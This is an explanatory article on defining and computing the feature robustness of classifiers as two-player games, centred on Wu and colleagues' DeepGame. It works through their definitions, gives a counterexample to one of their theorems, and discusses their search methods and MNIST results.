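# Feature robustness of classifiers as a competitive game

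## What is a feature, and who plays against whom?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier might sort photographs into cats, dogs and traffic signs. Most classifiers are made by training, in which a program adjusts the rule's internal numbers, called parameters, until the rule classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly.

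People who dislike a classifier's answers can change its inputs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) describes how spammers got past early filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. A classifier is feature-robust if its decision stays the same under such changes to an input's features, which may be the words of an email, the fields of a loan form or the regions of an image. The paper treats the contest between filter and spammer as a game. Other researchers have since used games too, but some choose different players or define features differently.

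### Inputs, boundaries and adversarial examples

A program turns an email or a photograph into a list of numbers before a classifier handles it. Each position in the list is an input dimension. A simple spam filter may have one dimension for each word in a vocabulary, with the value 1 if the email contains the word and 0 otherwise. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1.

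A list of n numbers is a point in a space with n axes, and a classifier divides that space into territories that belong to the different classes. The decision boundary is the frontier between them. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for every listed word that an email contains and marks the email as spam when the total exceeds a threshold. Its decision boundary consists of the points where the total exactly equals the threshold. (Usage varies. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, at one point keep "decision boundary" for the true division between classes and call the learned one the "classification boundary". Adversarial examples, they remark, tend to lie where the two come apart.)

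An adversarial example is, roughly, an input that a small change has pushed across a classifier's decision boundary when its class should not have changed. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) give a stricter definition in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. Given an input that a human and the network classify alike, an adversarial example is a second input, within a set distance of the first, that the human labels the same way but the network labels differently. They add that the name is a historical accident, since no adversary need be involved. Wu and colleagues leave out the human and count any input within the set distance that the network assigns to another class. This shortcut is reasonable while the distance is too small for anyone to see a difference, but it becomes less reliable as the distance grows, because a photograph altered enough may really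 show something else.

In the games on feature changes, the classifier is already trained when anyone tampers with an input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) calls such tampering evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data.

### Three things called a "feature"

In the oldest usage, a feature is a single measured value. Dalvi and colleagues write an input as a row of variables and call each one a feature or attribute. On a loan form, income and age are features. In the spam filter above, "contains the word 'free'" is a feature and exactly one input dimension.

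This works badly for pictures. The blue value of one pixel in a photograph is an input dimension, but hardly anyone would call it a characteristic of the scene. People who study image classifiers therefore often use "feature" for a group of dimensions. Wu and colleagues divide an example picture into "Sky", "Trees", "Cat" and "Grass". They require the groups to form a feature partition, which means that every input dimension belongs to exactly one feature.

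There is more than one way to divide an image into features. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) used SIFT, a standard computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive spots in an image, called keypoints, without using the network. Each keypoint has a position, a size and a strength. Keypoints alone may miss parts of the picture, so Wicker and colleagues spread each one into a bell-shaped distribution over the surrounding pixels. Wu and colleagues later computed partitions from SIFT features, and also tried a method that groups input dimensions by how sensitive the network's output is to them. The same photograph can have quite different features under different methods, so a statement about the robustness of "the features" always assumes one particular division.

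In the third usage, a feature is a quantity inside a neural network, which computes its answer in successive layers. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the layers between input and output as extracting features from raw data. In the networks most common for images, a layer produces a "feature map", a grid of numbers that might be high wherever the cat picture contains a sharp vertical edge. In a neural network that filters spam, a feature might rise when "free" and "pills" occur together. An attacker cannot set these quantities directly. A spammer can change them only by editing the message, for example by deleting a word.

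The players in the games below change inputs, so here a feature is a group of input dimensions that a player changes together. This definition covers both a single measured value and a region of an image. For a spam filter with one dimension per word, the feature partition puts each dimension in its own group.

### How large is a change?

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it. Four measures are in common use, and changes to two values are enough to show how they differ. Suppose change A raises the first value by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.4, while change B leaves the first value unchanged and raises the second by 0.5.

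| Measure | What it computes | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | the sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Which of the two is smaller? By L0 and L1 it is B, by L-infinity it is A, and L2 has them level. L0 suits a spammer who pays for each word altered, however the word is altered. L-infinity suits a faint haze over a whole photograph, since it ignores how many pixels the haze touches. (Mathematicians call the other three measures norms. L0 does not strictly qualify, because doubling a change ought to double its size and L0 stays where it was. Most authors call it a norm regardless.)

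A classifier has norm-bounded robustness at an input if its decision stays the same for every input within a given distance, measured by a single norm over all dimensions. This definition does not use features.

### The vocabulary of games

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game, in the mathematical sense, as two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player does at every point where they have to choose. The payoff is the number a player receives once every player has chosen a strategy.

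Here is a small game with invented numbers. A spammer is about to send 100 emails that advertise medicines, all containing the words "free" and "pills". A filter designer must put all the weight on one of these two words, and the filter will block every email that contains it. The spammer has time to remove only one of the words. The spammer can remove "free" from all 100 emails but "pills" from only 60, because the other 40 make no sense unless they name the product. The table gives the number of emails that get through.

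| | Spammer removes "free" | Spammer removes "pills" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weights "free" | 100 | 0 |
| Filter weights "pills" | 0 | 60 |

Suppose the spammer gains one point and the designer loses one point for each email that gets through. The two payoffs then sum to zero in every cell, so the game is zero-sum. It is also competitive, because the spammer wants to maximise the number of emails that get through and the designer wants to minimise it.

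A cautious designer might compare the worst outcome of each choice. The worst case is 100 emails with the weight on "free" and 60 with the weight on "pills". Choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome is called playing minimax, and here it means putting the weight on "pills".

But a spammer who expects the designer to weight "pills" will remove "pills", and a designer who expects that would prefer to weight "free". A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium, because the designer would want to switch words in any cell where emails get through, and the spammer would want to switch in any cell where none do.

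The game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. Suppose the designer weights "free" with probability 3/8 and "pills" with probability 5/8. If the spammer removes "free", the expected number of emails that get through is 3/8 of 100, or 37.5. If the spammer removes "pills", it is 5/8 of 60, which is also 37.5. If the spammer also removes "free" with probability 3/8 and "pills" with probability 5/8, the expected number is 37.5 whichever word the designer weights. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and 37.5 is the value of the game. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

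So far neither player has seen the other's move. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other replies knowing that choice. With the same table, if the designer has to commit first, the best choice is "pills", and 60 emails get through. If the spammer commits first, the designer weights whichever word is left and blocks everything. The designer of a filter already in service has often moved first, since a spammer can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Dalvi and colleagues use a longer sequence in which the designer first builds a filter as if nobody would tamper with the mail, the spammer replies to that filter, and the designer replies to the spammer.

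### A fixed classifier, or one that moves

In both families of games, a perturbing player changes feature values to make the classifier err. The families differ in who that player's opponent is.

In one family of games, the classifier is fixed and neither player can change its parameters. Each game concerns a single input, such as a photograph of a cat, and the players take turns. In the version by Wu and colleagues, one player selects a feature and the other makes a small change within it. They repeat this until the network's decision flips or the total change exceeds a limit. The perturbing player tries to reach an adversarial example as close as possible to the original input. If the feature-selecting player also tries to minimise this distance, the game is cooperative and no longer zero-sum. If that player instead tries to maximise the distance, the game is competitive, and that player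 protects the network's decision by selecting features where changes do the least harm.

The earlier paper by Wicker and colleagues assigns the players' roles differently. In that paper, the player who selects features always wants a small distance, while the player who picks the pixels may cooperate, resist or act at random.

The game includes a feature-selecting player so that we can ask whether restricting which features an attacker may change keeps a given amount of tampering from succeeding against the classifier. Hardly anyone has this role in the real world. For example, no opponent decides which part of a traffic sign a vandal may spray-paint.

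In the other family, the classifier is itself an opponent, and choosing its parameters is a move. The filter designer in the table plays this kind of game. In Dalvi and colleagues' version, Classifier chooses a rule for labelling inputs, and Adversary chooses how to alter the malicious ones. Each player has its own payoff, and every feature Adversary changes reduces its payoff, so the game need not be zero-sum. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) instead sets up a minimax game in which the builder picks the parameters and the opponent deletes up to a fixed number of features from each example, choosing those whose removal does the most harm given those parameters.

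Features can also disappear by accident. A word such as "hurricane" may mark spam reliably in the training data and then drop out of use, and a digital camera's pixels can fail one by one. Globerson and Roweis treat such accidents as if an enemy had arranged them, so that they don't have to guess which features will disappear. They want to avoid a classifier that relies too heavily on any one feature. The table shows why, because its designer had to rely entirely on one word. If the designer could give each word enough weight to block an email by itself, the designer would lose nothing when the spammer removed "free", though the filter would also block more legitimate mail.

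A game on a fixed classifier measures its robustness at one input, as a distance, and leaves the classifier unchanged. If a player chooses the classifier's parameters, the aim is to make the classifier robust, and the result is a different classifier, chosen for its performance over a whole set of examples. That classifier may still be fragile at a particular photograph or email, and a good result for one photograph is little evidence of a good result for another.

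## How is feature robustness defined as a game on a fixed classifier?

Wu and colleagues define two distances for an input that a trained network has classified. The maximum safe radius, or MSR, is the distance from the input to its nearest adversarial example when the perturbing player may change anything. The feature robustness value, or FR, is the distance the same player needs when an opponent chooses which feature that player may change. They define FR by a formula, then describe a turn-based game and claim that its value matches the formula. The claim fails in a simple example with two features, so conclusions about features can depend on which definition we use.

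### The earlier game

Wicker and colleagues devised the game to search for adversarial examples. In each round, one player picks a SIFT keypoint, and the other picks pixels and raises or lowers their values by a fixed amount. Play continues until the network assigns the picture to a chosen wrong class, or until the picture is more than a set distance from the original. The payoff is 1 divided by the distance between the final picture and the original, so an adversarial example at distance 0.5 has a payoff of 2, and one at 0.25 has a payoff of 4.

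Since the keypoint player always plays for a high payoff, the outcome depends on how the pixel player behaves. Wicker and colleagues define a "severity interval", which runs from the distance the players reach when they cooperate to the distance they reach when the pixel player resists. If the pixel player plays at random, the distance falls between the two. In the experiments the pixel player cooperated, so both players searched for the nearest adversarial example.

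A resisting pixel player is odd because the game then measures how close the players get when one chooses the region well and the other chooses the pixels as badly as possible. An attacker has no reason to choose pixels badly, though someone else might restrict the region the attacker can change. Wu and colleagues instead let the feature-selecting player either help or resist, and left out the random player.

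The features don't overlap, so the feature-selecting player controls which ones the perturbing player can alter. If "Cat" and "Grass" shared a pixel, the perturbing player could alter part of the cat even when only the grass was open to perturbation.

### The maximum safe radius

The definition needs a network, an original input x, a distance measure such as L1 or L2, and a limit d on how far anyone will search. It also needs a target class c, different from the class that the network gives to x. An adversarial example is then any input within distance d of x that the network assigns to c. The maximum safe radius is

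MSR(x) = the smallest distance ‖x − x′‖ over all adversarial examples x′.

If there is no adversarial example within distance d, Wu and colleagues set MSR to d + ε, a number slightly greater than d. This value only means that the nearest adversarial example, if one exists, is farther away than d.

The MSR depends on the target class. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "speed limit 70". The nearest input that it classifies as "speed limit 80" is 0.9 away, and the nearest that it classifies as "stop" is 0.5 away. The MSR is then 0.9 for the target "speed limit 80" and 0.5 for the target "stop". The smallest MSR over all the wrong classes measures robustness to any misclassification.

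An upper bound on the MSR is much easier to prove than a lower bound. A single adversarial example at distance 2 proves that the MSR is at most 2, but proving that it is exactly 2 requires showing that none of the infinitely many closer inputs is adversarial.

### The formula for feature robustness

For FR, the perturbing player has to work inside whichever feature the opponent names. Let z stand for the current input, which is x at the start. The definition has two parts:

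FR(z) = the largest value of V(λ, z) over all features λ.

V(λ, z) is the distance still to be paid after the feature-selecting player has named the feature λ. It takes one of three values:

- 0, if z is already an adversarial example;
- d + ε, if no change inside λ alone turns z into an adversarial example;
- otherwise, the smallest value of ‖z − z′‖ + FR(z′) over all inputs z′ that lie within d of x and differ from z only inside λ.

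The formula for FR is recursive. The feature-selecting player chooses the feature that will make the total distance as large as possible. The perturbing player then moves from z to a new input z′ by changing only that feature, adding the distance between them to the total. If z′ is an adversarial example, the game ends. Otherwise, the feature-selecting player chooses again, possibly the same feature, and play continues from z′.

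FR is never smaller than MSR. Every successful sequence of moves ends at an adversarial example, and the total length of the moves is at least the straight-line distance from x to that example. This distance is at least MSR, because no adversarial example is closer. If the perturbing player cannot succeed, FR is d + ε, which MSR never exceeds.

MSR and FR are equal when the partition has a single feature containing every input dimension, because the feature-selecting player has nothing to decide and the perturbing player can choose the nearest adversarial example. Wu and colleagues call MSR an "absolute" safety radius and FR a "relative" one. No adversarial examples lie within the MSR, while some lie between MSR and FR but the right restriction on features keeps the perturbing player from reaching them.

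### A worked example with four features

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat divided into four features. They count changed pixels (L0) to keep the arithmetic simple. Their approximation guarantees do not extend to L0, but the example doesn't depend on them. If the perturbing player may change pixels anywhere, two are enough to change the class, so MSR = 2. Within a single feature, the player needs three pixels for "Sky", four for "Trees", three for "Cat" and five for "Grass".

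These four numbers are the per-feature radii. Each is the maximum safe radius of the picture when only its feature may change. All four are larger than 2, so any two-pixel adversarial example must change two different features.

The example uses what the paper calls a simpler variant of feature robustness. This variant considers one feature at a time and takes the largest radius, which is 5, for "Grass". The implications for a defender depend on the search limit d and on a budget d′, the amount of change that the perturbing player can make. The paper works through three cases.

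In one example, the search limit is d = 4. Changing four pixels inside "Grass" never changes the class, so the value is 4 + ε, and "Grass" is a robust feature within that limit.

In another example, d = 10 and the value is 5, which is within the perturbing player's budget of 7. Seven pixels are enough whichever single feature the defender leaves open, so all the features are fragile.

In the remaining case, d = 10 and the budget is 4. The perturbing player could change the class by altering pixels across the whole picture, or in "Sky", "Cat" or "Trees" alone. But four pixels are too few if the player can alter only "Grass". The paper calls adversarial examples here controllable. "Grass" withstands four changed pixels, as it did when d was 4, but now we also know that a fifth would be enough to change the class.

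With d = 10, the same radii settle the outcome for every other budget too.

| Pixels the perturbing player can afford | Where they are enough to change the class | Features that are safe to leave open alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nowhere | any of the four |
| 2 | only across two features | any of the four |
| 3 | Sky; Cat | Trees or Grass |
| 4 | Sky; Cat; Trees | Grass |
| 5 or more | every feature | none |

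Wu and colleagues write that when FR exceeds d, there are robust features, and that restricting changes to "those features" rules out adversarial examples. The word "alone" in the table matters here, because this claim is true if only one robust feature is open to change but can be false if several are. Suppose a spam filter blocks any email containing "free" or "pills", and a spammer whose email contains both can only delete those words. Deleting either one achieves nothing, because the other still triggers the filter, so each word is a robust feature. Deleting both gets the email through.

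The same caution applies to a claim in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020), a doctoral thesis covering the same material. The thesis concludes that if "Cat" is the most vulnerable feature and a small ink stain on the cat does not change the class, the same stain on any other feature won't change it either. That holds for a stain that stays within one feature. But in the example, changing two pixels can change the class when they are not both in the same feature, so a two-pixel stain across the edge of the cat might change it.

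### The turn-based game

The formula lets the perturbing player make a change of any size inside the named feature, but in the game that Wu and colleagues build from it, the player moves in small fixed steps.

The game has two kinds of state. In the first, the state is the current input, and the feature-selecting player (the paper's Player I) names a feature without changing the input. In the second, the state is the input together with the named feature, and the perturbing player (Player II) chooses one input dimension inside the feature and adds or subtracts a fixed amount τ. For example, if τ = 0.1 and Player I names "Cat", Player II might raise the red value of one pixel of the cat from 0.4 to 0.5. A step that would take a value below 0 or above 1 stops at that limit.

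Play ends after a move by Player II if the network assigns the new input to the target class, or if the new input is further than d from the original. The reward is the distance between the original and final inputs. If the players randomise, the reward is the average over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to Wu and colleagues, the feature-selecting player needs only a rule that assigns one feature to each possible input, and doesn't need to randomise or remember how the current input came about.

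Player II always tries to minimize the reward, and in the cooperative game Player I does too. If the nearest adversarial example requires two steps in "Cat" and one in "Sky", Player I chooses "Cat" twice and "Sky" once. The players can reach any input that lies a whole number of steps from the original in each dimension, so the value of the cooperative game is the MSR, apart from rounding due to the fixed step size.

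In the competitive game, Player I tries to make the reward large. The value of this game equals a finite version of the FR formula (Theorem 4 of the paper). All values in the finite version also move in multiples of τ, but the perturbing player may change any number of dimensions inside the named feature in a single turn, each by any number of steps.

### Working out what the formula gives

The rest of this section is an independent check and does not come from Wu and colleagues. It assumes that the partition of the original input applies throughout, as it does in their game. It also assumes that a perturbing player who keeps making changes forever without reaching an adversarial example has failed. Without the second assumption, the formula would let the player delay the end of the game by making smaller and smaller changes.

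The radius of feature λ, written r(λ), is d + ε if changes to λ alone never produce an adversarial example within the limit. Whichever feature λ the opponent names first, the perturbing player can move directly to the nearest adversarial example reachable by changing λ alone, for a loss of r(λ). The player can therefore keep the loss to at most the largest per-feature radius.

Can the opponent force the player to pay that much? Yes, by naming the feature with the largest radius on every turn. All the changes then fall inside that one feature. The perturbing player can split the journey into as many moves as they like, but the moves cannot add up to less than the straight distance, and inside this feature no adversarial example is closer than its radius. So

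FR(x) = the largest r(λ) over all features λ.

In the cat example, the full recursive definition gives the same number as the simpler variant, and one move by each player is enough to determine it.

FR depends on the partition. Suppose we split "Grass" into two smaller features. Any perturbation allowed inside one half was already allowed inside the whole, so neither half has a smaller radius than "Grass" had. Splitting features can therefore raise FR but never lower it. Merging them has the opposite effect, and merging all of them into one feature makes FR equal to MSR.

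FR can also be high only because the partition includes an irrelevant feature. If one feature is a dark corner where changes never alter the network's classification, FR exceeds d however fragile the cat is. FR is the radius of the most robust feature, so it gives only an upper bound on the radii of the others.

### When the player can only take single steps

The perturbing player must move one step at a time, and after each step the opponent may name a different feature. A very small classifier is enough to show how much this switching matters.

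Suppose there are two features, each with a single value. Both values start at 0, and the class changes as soon as either reaches 0.3. The step τ is 0.1, the measure is L1 and the search limit is d = 1. For now, the perturbing player can only raise values.

The formula gives 0.3 because each feature has a radius of 0.3. The finite version also gives 0.3 because it lets the player take three steps in one turn. In the game, however, the player who selects features can alternate between them.

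| Turn | Feature named | Values after the step | L1 distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | second | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | first | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | second | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | first | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 |

After the third turn, the perturbing player has made changes totaling 0.3. These would have changed the class if they had all been in one feature, but the class is still the same. After the fourth turn, both values stand at 0.2, so the next step must take one of them to 0.3, and the feature-selecting player can no longer prevent the class from changing. The changes then total 0.5, which is the value of the game.

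Smaller steps widen the gap between the value of the game and the formula's 0.3. With τ = 0.01, the feature-selecting player can bring both values up to 0.29 before the class changes, and the value of the game is 0.59. In general it is 0.6 − τ. Adding features also widens the gap. With ten features of the same kind, τ = 0.1 and the search limit raised to d = 3, the feature-selecting player can bring all ten values up to 0.2 before the final step, so the value of the game is 2.1, while the formula still gives 0.3.

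The choice of measure matters as well. By L2, the final position in the table is about 0.36 from the start. By L-infinity it is 0.3, so in this example the game and the formula agree. (There is a further difference between them. The formula adds up the lengths of the moves, while the game measures the straight distance from start to finish. By L1 the two methods give the same total as long as no step reverses an earlier one, so this does not explain the gap between 0.3 and 0.5.)

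The difference can lead to a false conclusion about features. If we keep the L1 measure and τ = 0.1 but lower the search limit to d = 0.4, the formula still gives 0.3, which is below the limit and correctly implies that both features are fragile. In the game, the fifth step takes the input to a distance of 0.5, so the perturbing player fails to find an adversarial example within the limit. By the paper's rule, a value above d means that at least one feature is robust. But neither is, because the perturbing player can change the class at a distance of 0.3 if we leave either feature open by itself.

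### What goes wrong in the proof

Theorem 4 equates the value of the competitive game with the finite formula, so the two-feature example is a counterexample. One half of the proof is meant to show that the game's value is at least the formula's. This half is correct if endless play counts as failure, because the feature-selecting player can name the most robust feature on every turn. In the example, the game's value is 0.5 and the formula's is 0.3.

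The other half is the argument that the value of the game is at most the value of the formula, and it fails in the example. Wu and colleagues argue that the steps can come in any order, since only the final input affects the reward. A given collection of steps does lead to the same input in any order, as long as none of them runs into the end of the range. But the feature-selecting player also decides which features the steps fall in, and can keep the perturbing player from ever completing the three steps in one feature that the formula depends on.

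The same reasoning causes no problem in the cooperative game, because the feature-selecting player wants the perturbing player to finish and will name whichever feature contains the next useful step. The example therefore does not affect the theorem about MSR.

The paper's formal description of Player II's move mentions a set of dimensions inside the named feature, but the surrounding text limits the player to one dimension at a time. If the player could change a whole set of dimensions by one step each, play would go faster in large features. This would make no difference to the example, because each feature there has only one dimension.

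### Can play go on for ever?

In the example, the perturbing player could only raise values. The game as defined also allows lowering them, so the player can undo earlier steps.

Wu and colleagues say that "every infinite path has a finite prefix which can be terminated", meaning that any play must eventually produce an adversarial example or exceed the distance limit. Wicker and colleagues had made the same claim about the earlier game. Wu and colleagues add that fixed steps prevent a player from changing a dimension by smaller and smaller amounts. That is right, but play may still never end, because a player can keep returning to the same inputs.

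Suppose both values start at 0.5 and the class changes when either reaches 0.8. When the opponent names a feature at 0.5, the perturbing player raises it to 0.6. When the opponent names a feature at 0.6, the player lowers it back to 0.5. Neither value leaves this range, so the class never changes and the distance never exceeds 0.2. Stalling is even easier in the original example, where both values start at 0 and trying to lower one leaves it unchanged.

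The reward is undefined for such a play, because the definition assigns a distance only when play ends. This hardly matters in the cooperative game, where both players want to reach an adversarial example quickly. But in the competitive game, if there is no penalty for endless play, stalling is an excellent strategy for the perturbing player, and we can learn nothing about the network from the value of the game.

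The natural remedy is to treat a perturbing player who never finishes as having failed, with a reward of d + ε. Even then, the ability to undo steps does not bring the value in the example back down to 0.3. The feature-selecting player can avoid naming a feature at 0.2 unless both features are at 0.2. The class can then change only from the position where both values are 0.2, so play either ends at 0.5 or goes on forever. The perturbing player can guarantee 0.5 by raising a value on every turn. The value is therefore 0.5 whether or not steps can be undone, and Theorem 4 fails in both versions.

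### The thesis, and a consistent definition

Wu, the lead author, did not correct these points in a later thesis. Chapter 5 of the thesis renames some symbols and adds explanations in plain words, but its recursive formula still allows changes of any size within a feature, and its game still moves one step at a time. The theorem reappears as Theorem 9, with the same remark about ordering in its proof. The thesis also repeats the claim about infinite paths.

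Either of two easy changes would make the game match the formula. The first is to let the perturbing player make the whole change to the named feature in a single turn, as the finite formula already does. The second is to keep the single steps but have the feature-selecting player name one feature at the start, which stays open until play ends. If endless play counts as failure, both versions give the largest per-feature radius, to within the size of the steps.

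Wu and colleagues seem to have meant feature robustness to be the largest per-feature radius. They explain that their algorithm for the competitive game stores the MSR of each feature in one value and the largest of these, as the FR of the input, in another. The cat example and the three cases about budgets work the same way. It makes sense to use this definition and to treat the recursion as a roundabout way of writing it.

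The game with single steps and a free choice of feature on every turn is also legitimate, but its value is a different distance, the one the perturbing player needs against a guard who sees each small change and can then close one region and open another. An attacker who alters a photograph before submitting it does not face such a guard.

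## How is the value of that game computed, and what did the experiments find?

Fixing the step τ and the search limit d makes the number of positions in the game finite, but there are still far too many for a computer to work through. Wu and colleagues therefore compute an upper and a lower bound on the game's value and try to make them converge. Their program, DeepGame, only visits inputs that lie a whole number of steps from the original, so they also need an argument that covers the inputs in between.

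### From infinitely many inputs to a grid

The inputs the players can reach form a grid with neighbouring points τ apart. Every other input lies in a grid cell, a box with sides of length τ. In n dimensions, the diagonal of this box is τ√n in the L2 norm, nτ in L1 and τ in L-infinity. Every input is within half a diagonal of the nearest grid point.

Even if the network gives a grid point the same class as the original image, an input half a diagonal away could have another class if the network's output changed fast enough in between. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change. The network gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1, and a Lipschitz constant for a class is a number h such that moving the input by a distance s changes the confidence in that class by at most h × s. All the usual kinds of network layer have such constants. A loose constant, larger than necessary,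 is easy to compute but requires a finer grid.

The margin at an input is the network's confidence in the winning class minus its confidence in the runner-up. As the input moves, the first can fall and the second can rise, each no faster than its Lipschitz constant allows. The class therefore cannot change until the input has moved at least

margin ÷ (sum of the two Lipschitz constants).

With more than two classes, the sum uses the winning class's constant and the largest constant among the others. If this distance is at least half a diagonal, every input whose nearest grid point is this one shares its class. Wu and colleagues require this at every grid point within the search limit. They then prove that the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a diagonal farther away than the nearest one anywhere. They prove the same error bound for FR, the distance the perturbing player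 needs when an opponent restricts the features.

As an example with invented values for the network, suppose a greyscale picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the margin is 0.9, the two Lipschitz constants add up to 2, and distance is measured in L2. The class cannot change within 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45 of the grid point. The diagonal of a cell is 28τ, and half of it must not exceed 0.45, so τ can be at most about 0.032. The error in the computed distance can then be as large as 0.45, equivalent to changing one pixel by nearly half its range. Each pixel has about 32 possible values on this grid, so the whole grid has about 10^1180 points before the search limit removes any.

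### Near the decision boundary

The condition must hold at every grid point, and the margin of 0.9 is for only one of them. At a grid point where the margin is 0.09, the step can be no larger than 0.0032. The margin approaches zero at the decision boundary, so the points that a finer grid adds closer to the boundary have even smaller margins.

If the search region contains an adversarial example, no step τ is small enough for the condition to hold at every grid point. The following argument for this does not come from the paper. In 784 dimensions, half the diagonal of a grid cell is 14τ in the L2 norm. If the condition holds at a grid point, every input within 14τ has the same class, including the neighbouring grid points, which are τ away. If the condition holds at every grid point, those neighbours share the class with their own neighbours too. Single steps connect the original image to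 every grid point within the search limit, so all of these points and the inputs between them would have the original's class, and the region could not contain an adversarial example.

The condition can therefore hold throughout the region only if the region contains no misclassified points. The same is true under the L1 distance. Under L-infinity, half a diagonal is only half a step, so the condition could hold despite misclassified points, but only if the boundary ran exactly midway between neighbouring grid points. The proof of the error bound uses the condition only at grid points that have the original class, but dropping the others does not help, because if any grid points are misclassified, at least one of them is next to a grid point with the original class.

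The theorem is correct, but its error bound gives no information about an actual radius such as 2.38. We can still use the method to certify a chosen limit d. If the condition holds at every grid point, no adversarial example lies within d. Wu's thesis identifies the need for a known Lipschitz constant as the method's key potential limitation, but knowing the constant exactly would not remove the difficulty at the boundary.

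### How large is the game?

Wu and colleagues show that the time needed to solve the game is polynomial in the number of positions, but the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. They estimate that the game tree, which has a branch for every possible move, has roughly 1,000^20 (10^60) nodes for small pictures such as handwritten digits and 50,000^100 (about 10^470) for the larger photographs of the ImageNet competition. Any program can therefore examine only a tiny part of the tree.

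### Upper bounds from random play

DeepGame computes upper bounds in both games with Monte Carlo tree search, which board-game programs also use. It builds the tree gradually by repeating four operations. At each node it stores the number of visits, the sum of the distances at which plays through that node ended, and the best final input so far.

1. Selection. The program walks down from the original image to the edge of the tree, choosing a branch at random at each node. The weight of a branch is d × (visits ÷ total distance) + √(2 ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits). Branches whose plays ended close to the original have a high first term, and branches with few visits have a high second term.
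2. Expansion. At the edge of the tree, it adds a node for every possible next move.
3. Simulation. From each new node, both players move at random until play ends.
4. Backpropagation. The program carries the final input and its distance back up to the root. A node of the perturbing player keeps the nearest input among its branches. In the competitive game, a node of the feature-selecting player keeps the farthest.

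For example, suppose d = 10 and the program has visited a node five times. Four plays went down branch A and ended at an average distance of 2, and one went down branch B and ended at 5. Branch A has weight 5 + 0.90 and branch B has weight 2 + 1.79, so the program chooses A about 61% of the time.

In the cooperative game, any adversarial example that the program finds gives a valid upper bound on the maximum safe radius. A simulation of the competitive game doesn't guarantee an upper bound on that game's value, because the feature-selecting player also moves at random and may let the class change sooner than a good player would. In the previous section's two-feature example, a random player might name the first feature three times in a row, and play would end at 0.3 although the value of the game is 0.5. Wu and colleagues claim an upper bound for this game as well, but their proof mostly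 refers to the cooperative case, where the problem doesn't arise.

The paper describes a safer method for its experiments, in which the program improves an upper bound for each feature and takes the largest of these bounds. If each search stays inside its own feature, this gives a valid upper bound on the largest per-feature radius, which is the sensible definition of FR anyway.

### Lower bounds from systematic search

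A lower bound requires showing that no sequence of moves does better, which random play cannot do. In the competitive game, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, which searches the tree systematically but skips branches that cannot affect the result. It keeps track of alpha, the largest distance that the feature-selecting player has secured so far, and beta, the smallest distance that the perturbing player has found within the current feature.

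In the picture of the cat, suppose the program has already established that "Grass" withstands four changed pixels and fails at five, so alpha is 5. It then finds an adversarial example in "Sky" with three changed pixels, so beta is 3. The radius of "Sky" therefore cannot be more than 3. The feature-selecting player can already get 5 by choosing "Grass", so the program can skip the rest of "Sky".

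Even with pruning, the program has to stop at some depth. If it has tried every sequence of up to ten steps inside a feature and the class has never changed, an adversarial example on the grid needs at least eleven steps. The program then searches one level deeper, and the lower bound rises.

For the cooperative game, which has no opponent, DeepGame uses A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. For each position at the edge of the tree, it adds the distance from the original to an estimate of the remaining distance, then explores the position with the lowest total. The estimate is the margin divided by the sum of the Lipschitz constants, as above. It never exceeds the true remaining distance, which makes the search "admissible".

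Adding these two distances is safe under L1 as long as no step undoes an earlier one. Under L2, the sum can be too high, because two steps of size τ on different pixels lead only 1.41τ from the start. Wu and colleagues also treat all positions at the same depth as equally far from the original, which is wrong under L2 for the same reason.

Stepwise lower bounds have a more basic problem on images. If the grid condition holds at the original picture, every input within half a grid cell's diagonal is safe without any search. For 784 pixels, that distance is 14τ. A search that moves τ at a time must look at least fourteen moves deep before it can improve on this bound, and more than 10^29 grid points are exactly fourteen moves away.

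### What DeepGame found in 2018

Wu and colleagues ran the program on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Their networks correctly classified 99.36% of the MNIST test images and 78.30% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

For a handwritten "4", the cooperative game gave a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84 on the maximum safe radius, measured in L2 distance. The lower bound is equivalent to changing one pixel by 3 of its 255 levels of grey, and the upper bound to turning about eight pixels from black to white. The bounds moved towards each other, which Wu and colleagues describe as converging, but they were still more than 200 times apart, so the network could be extremely fragile at this image or fairly robust.

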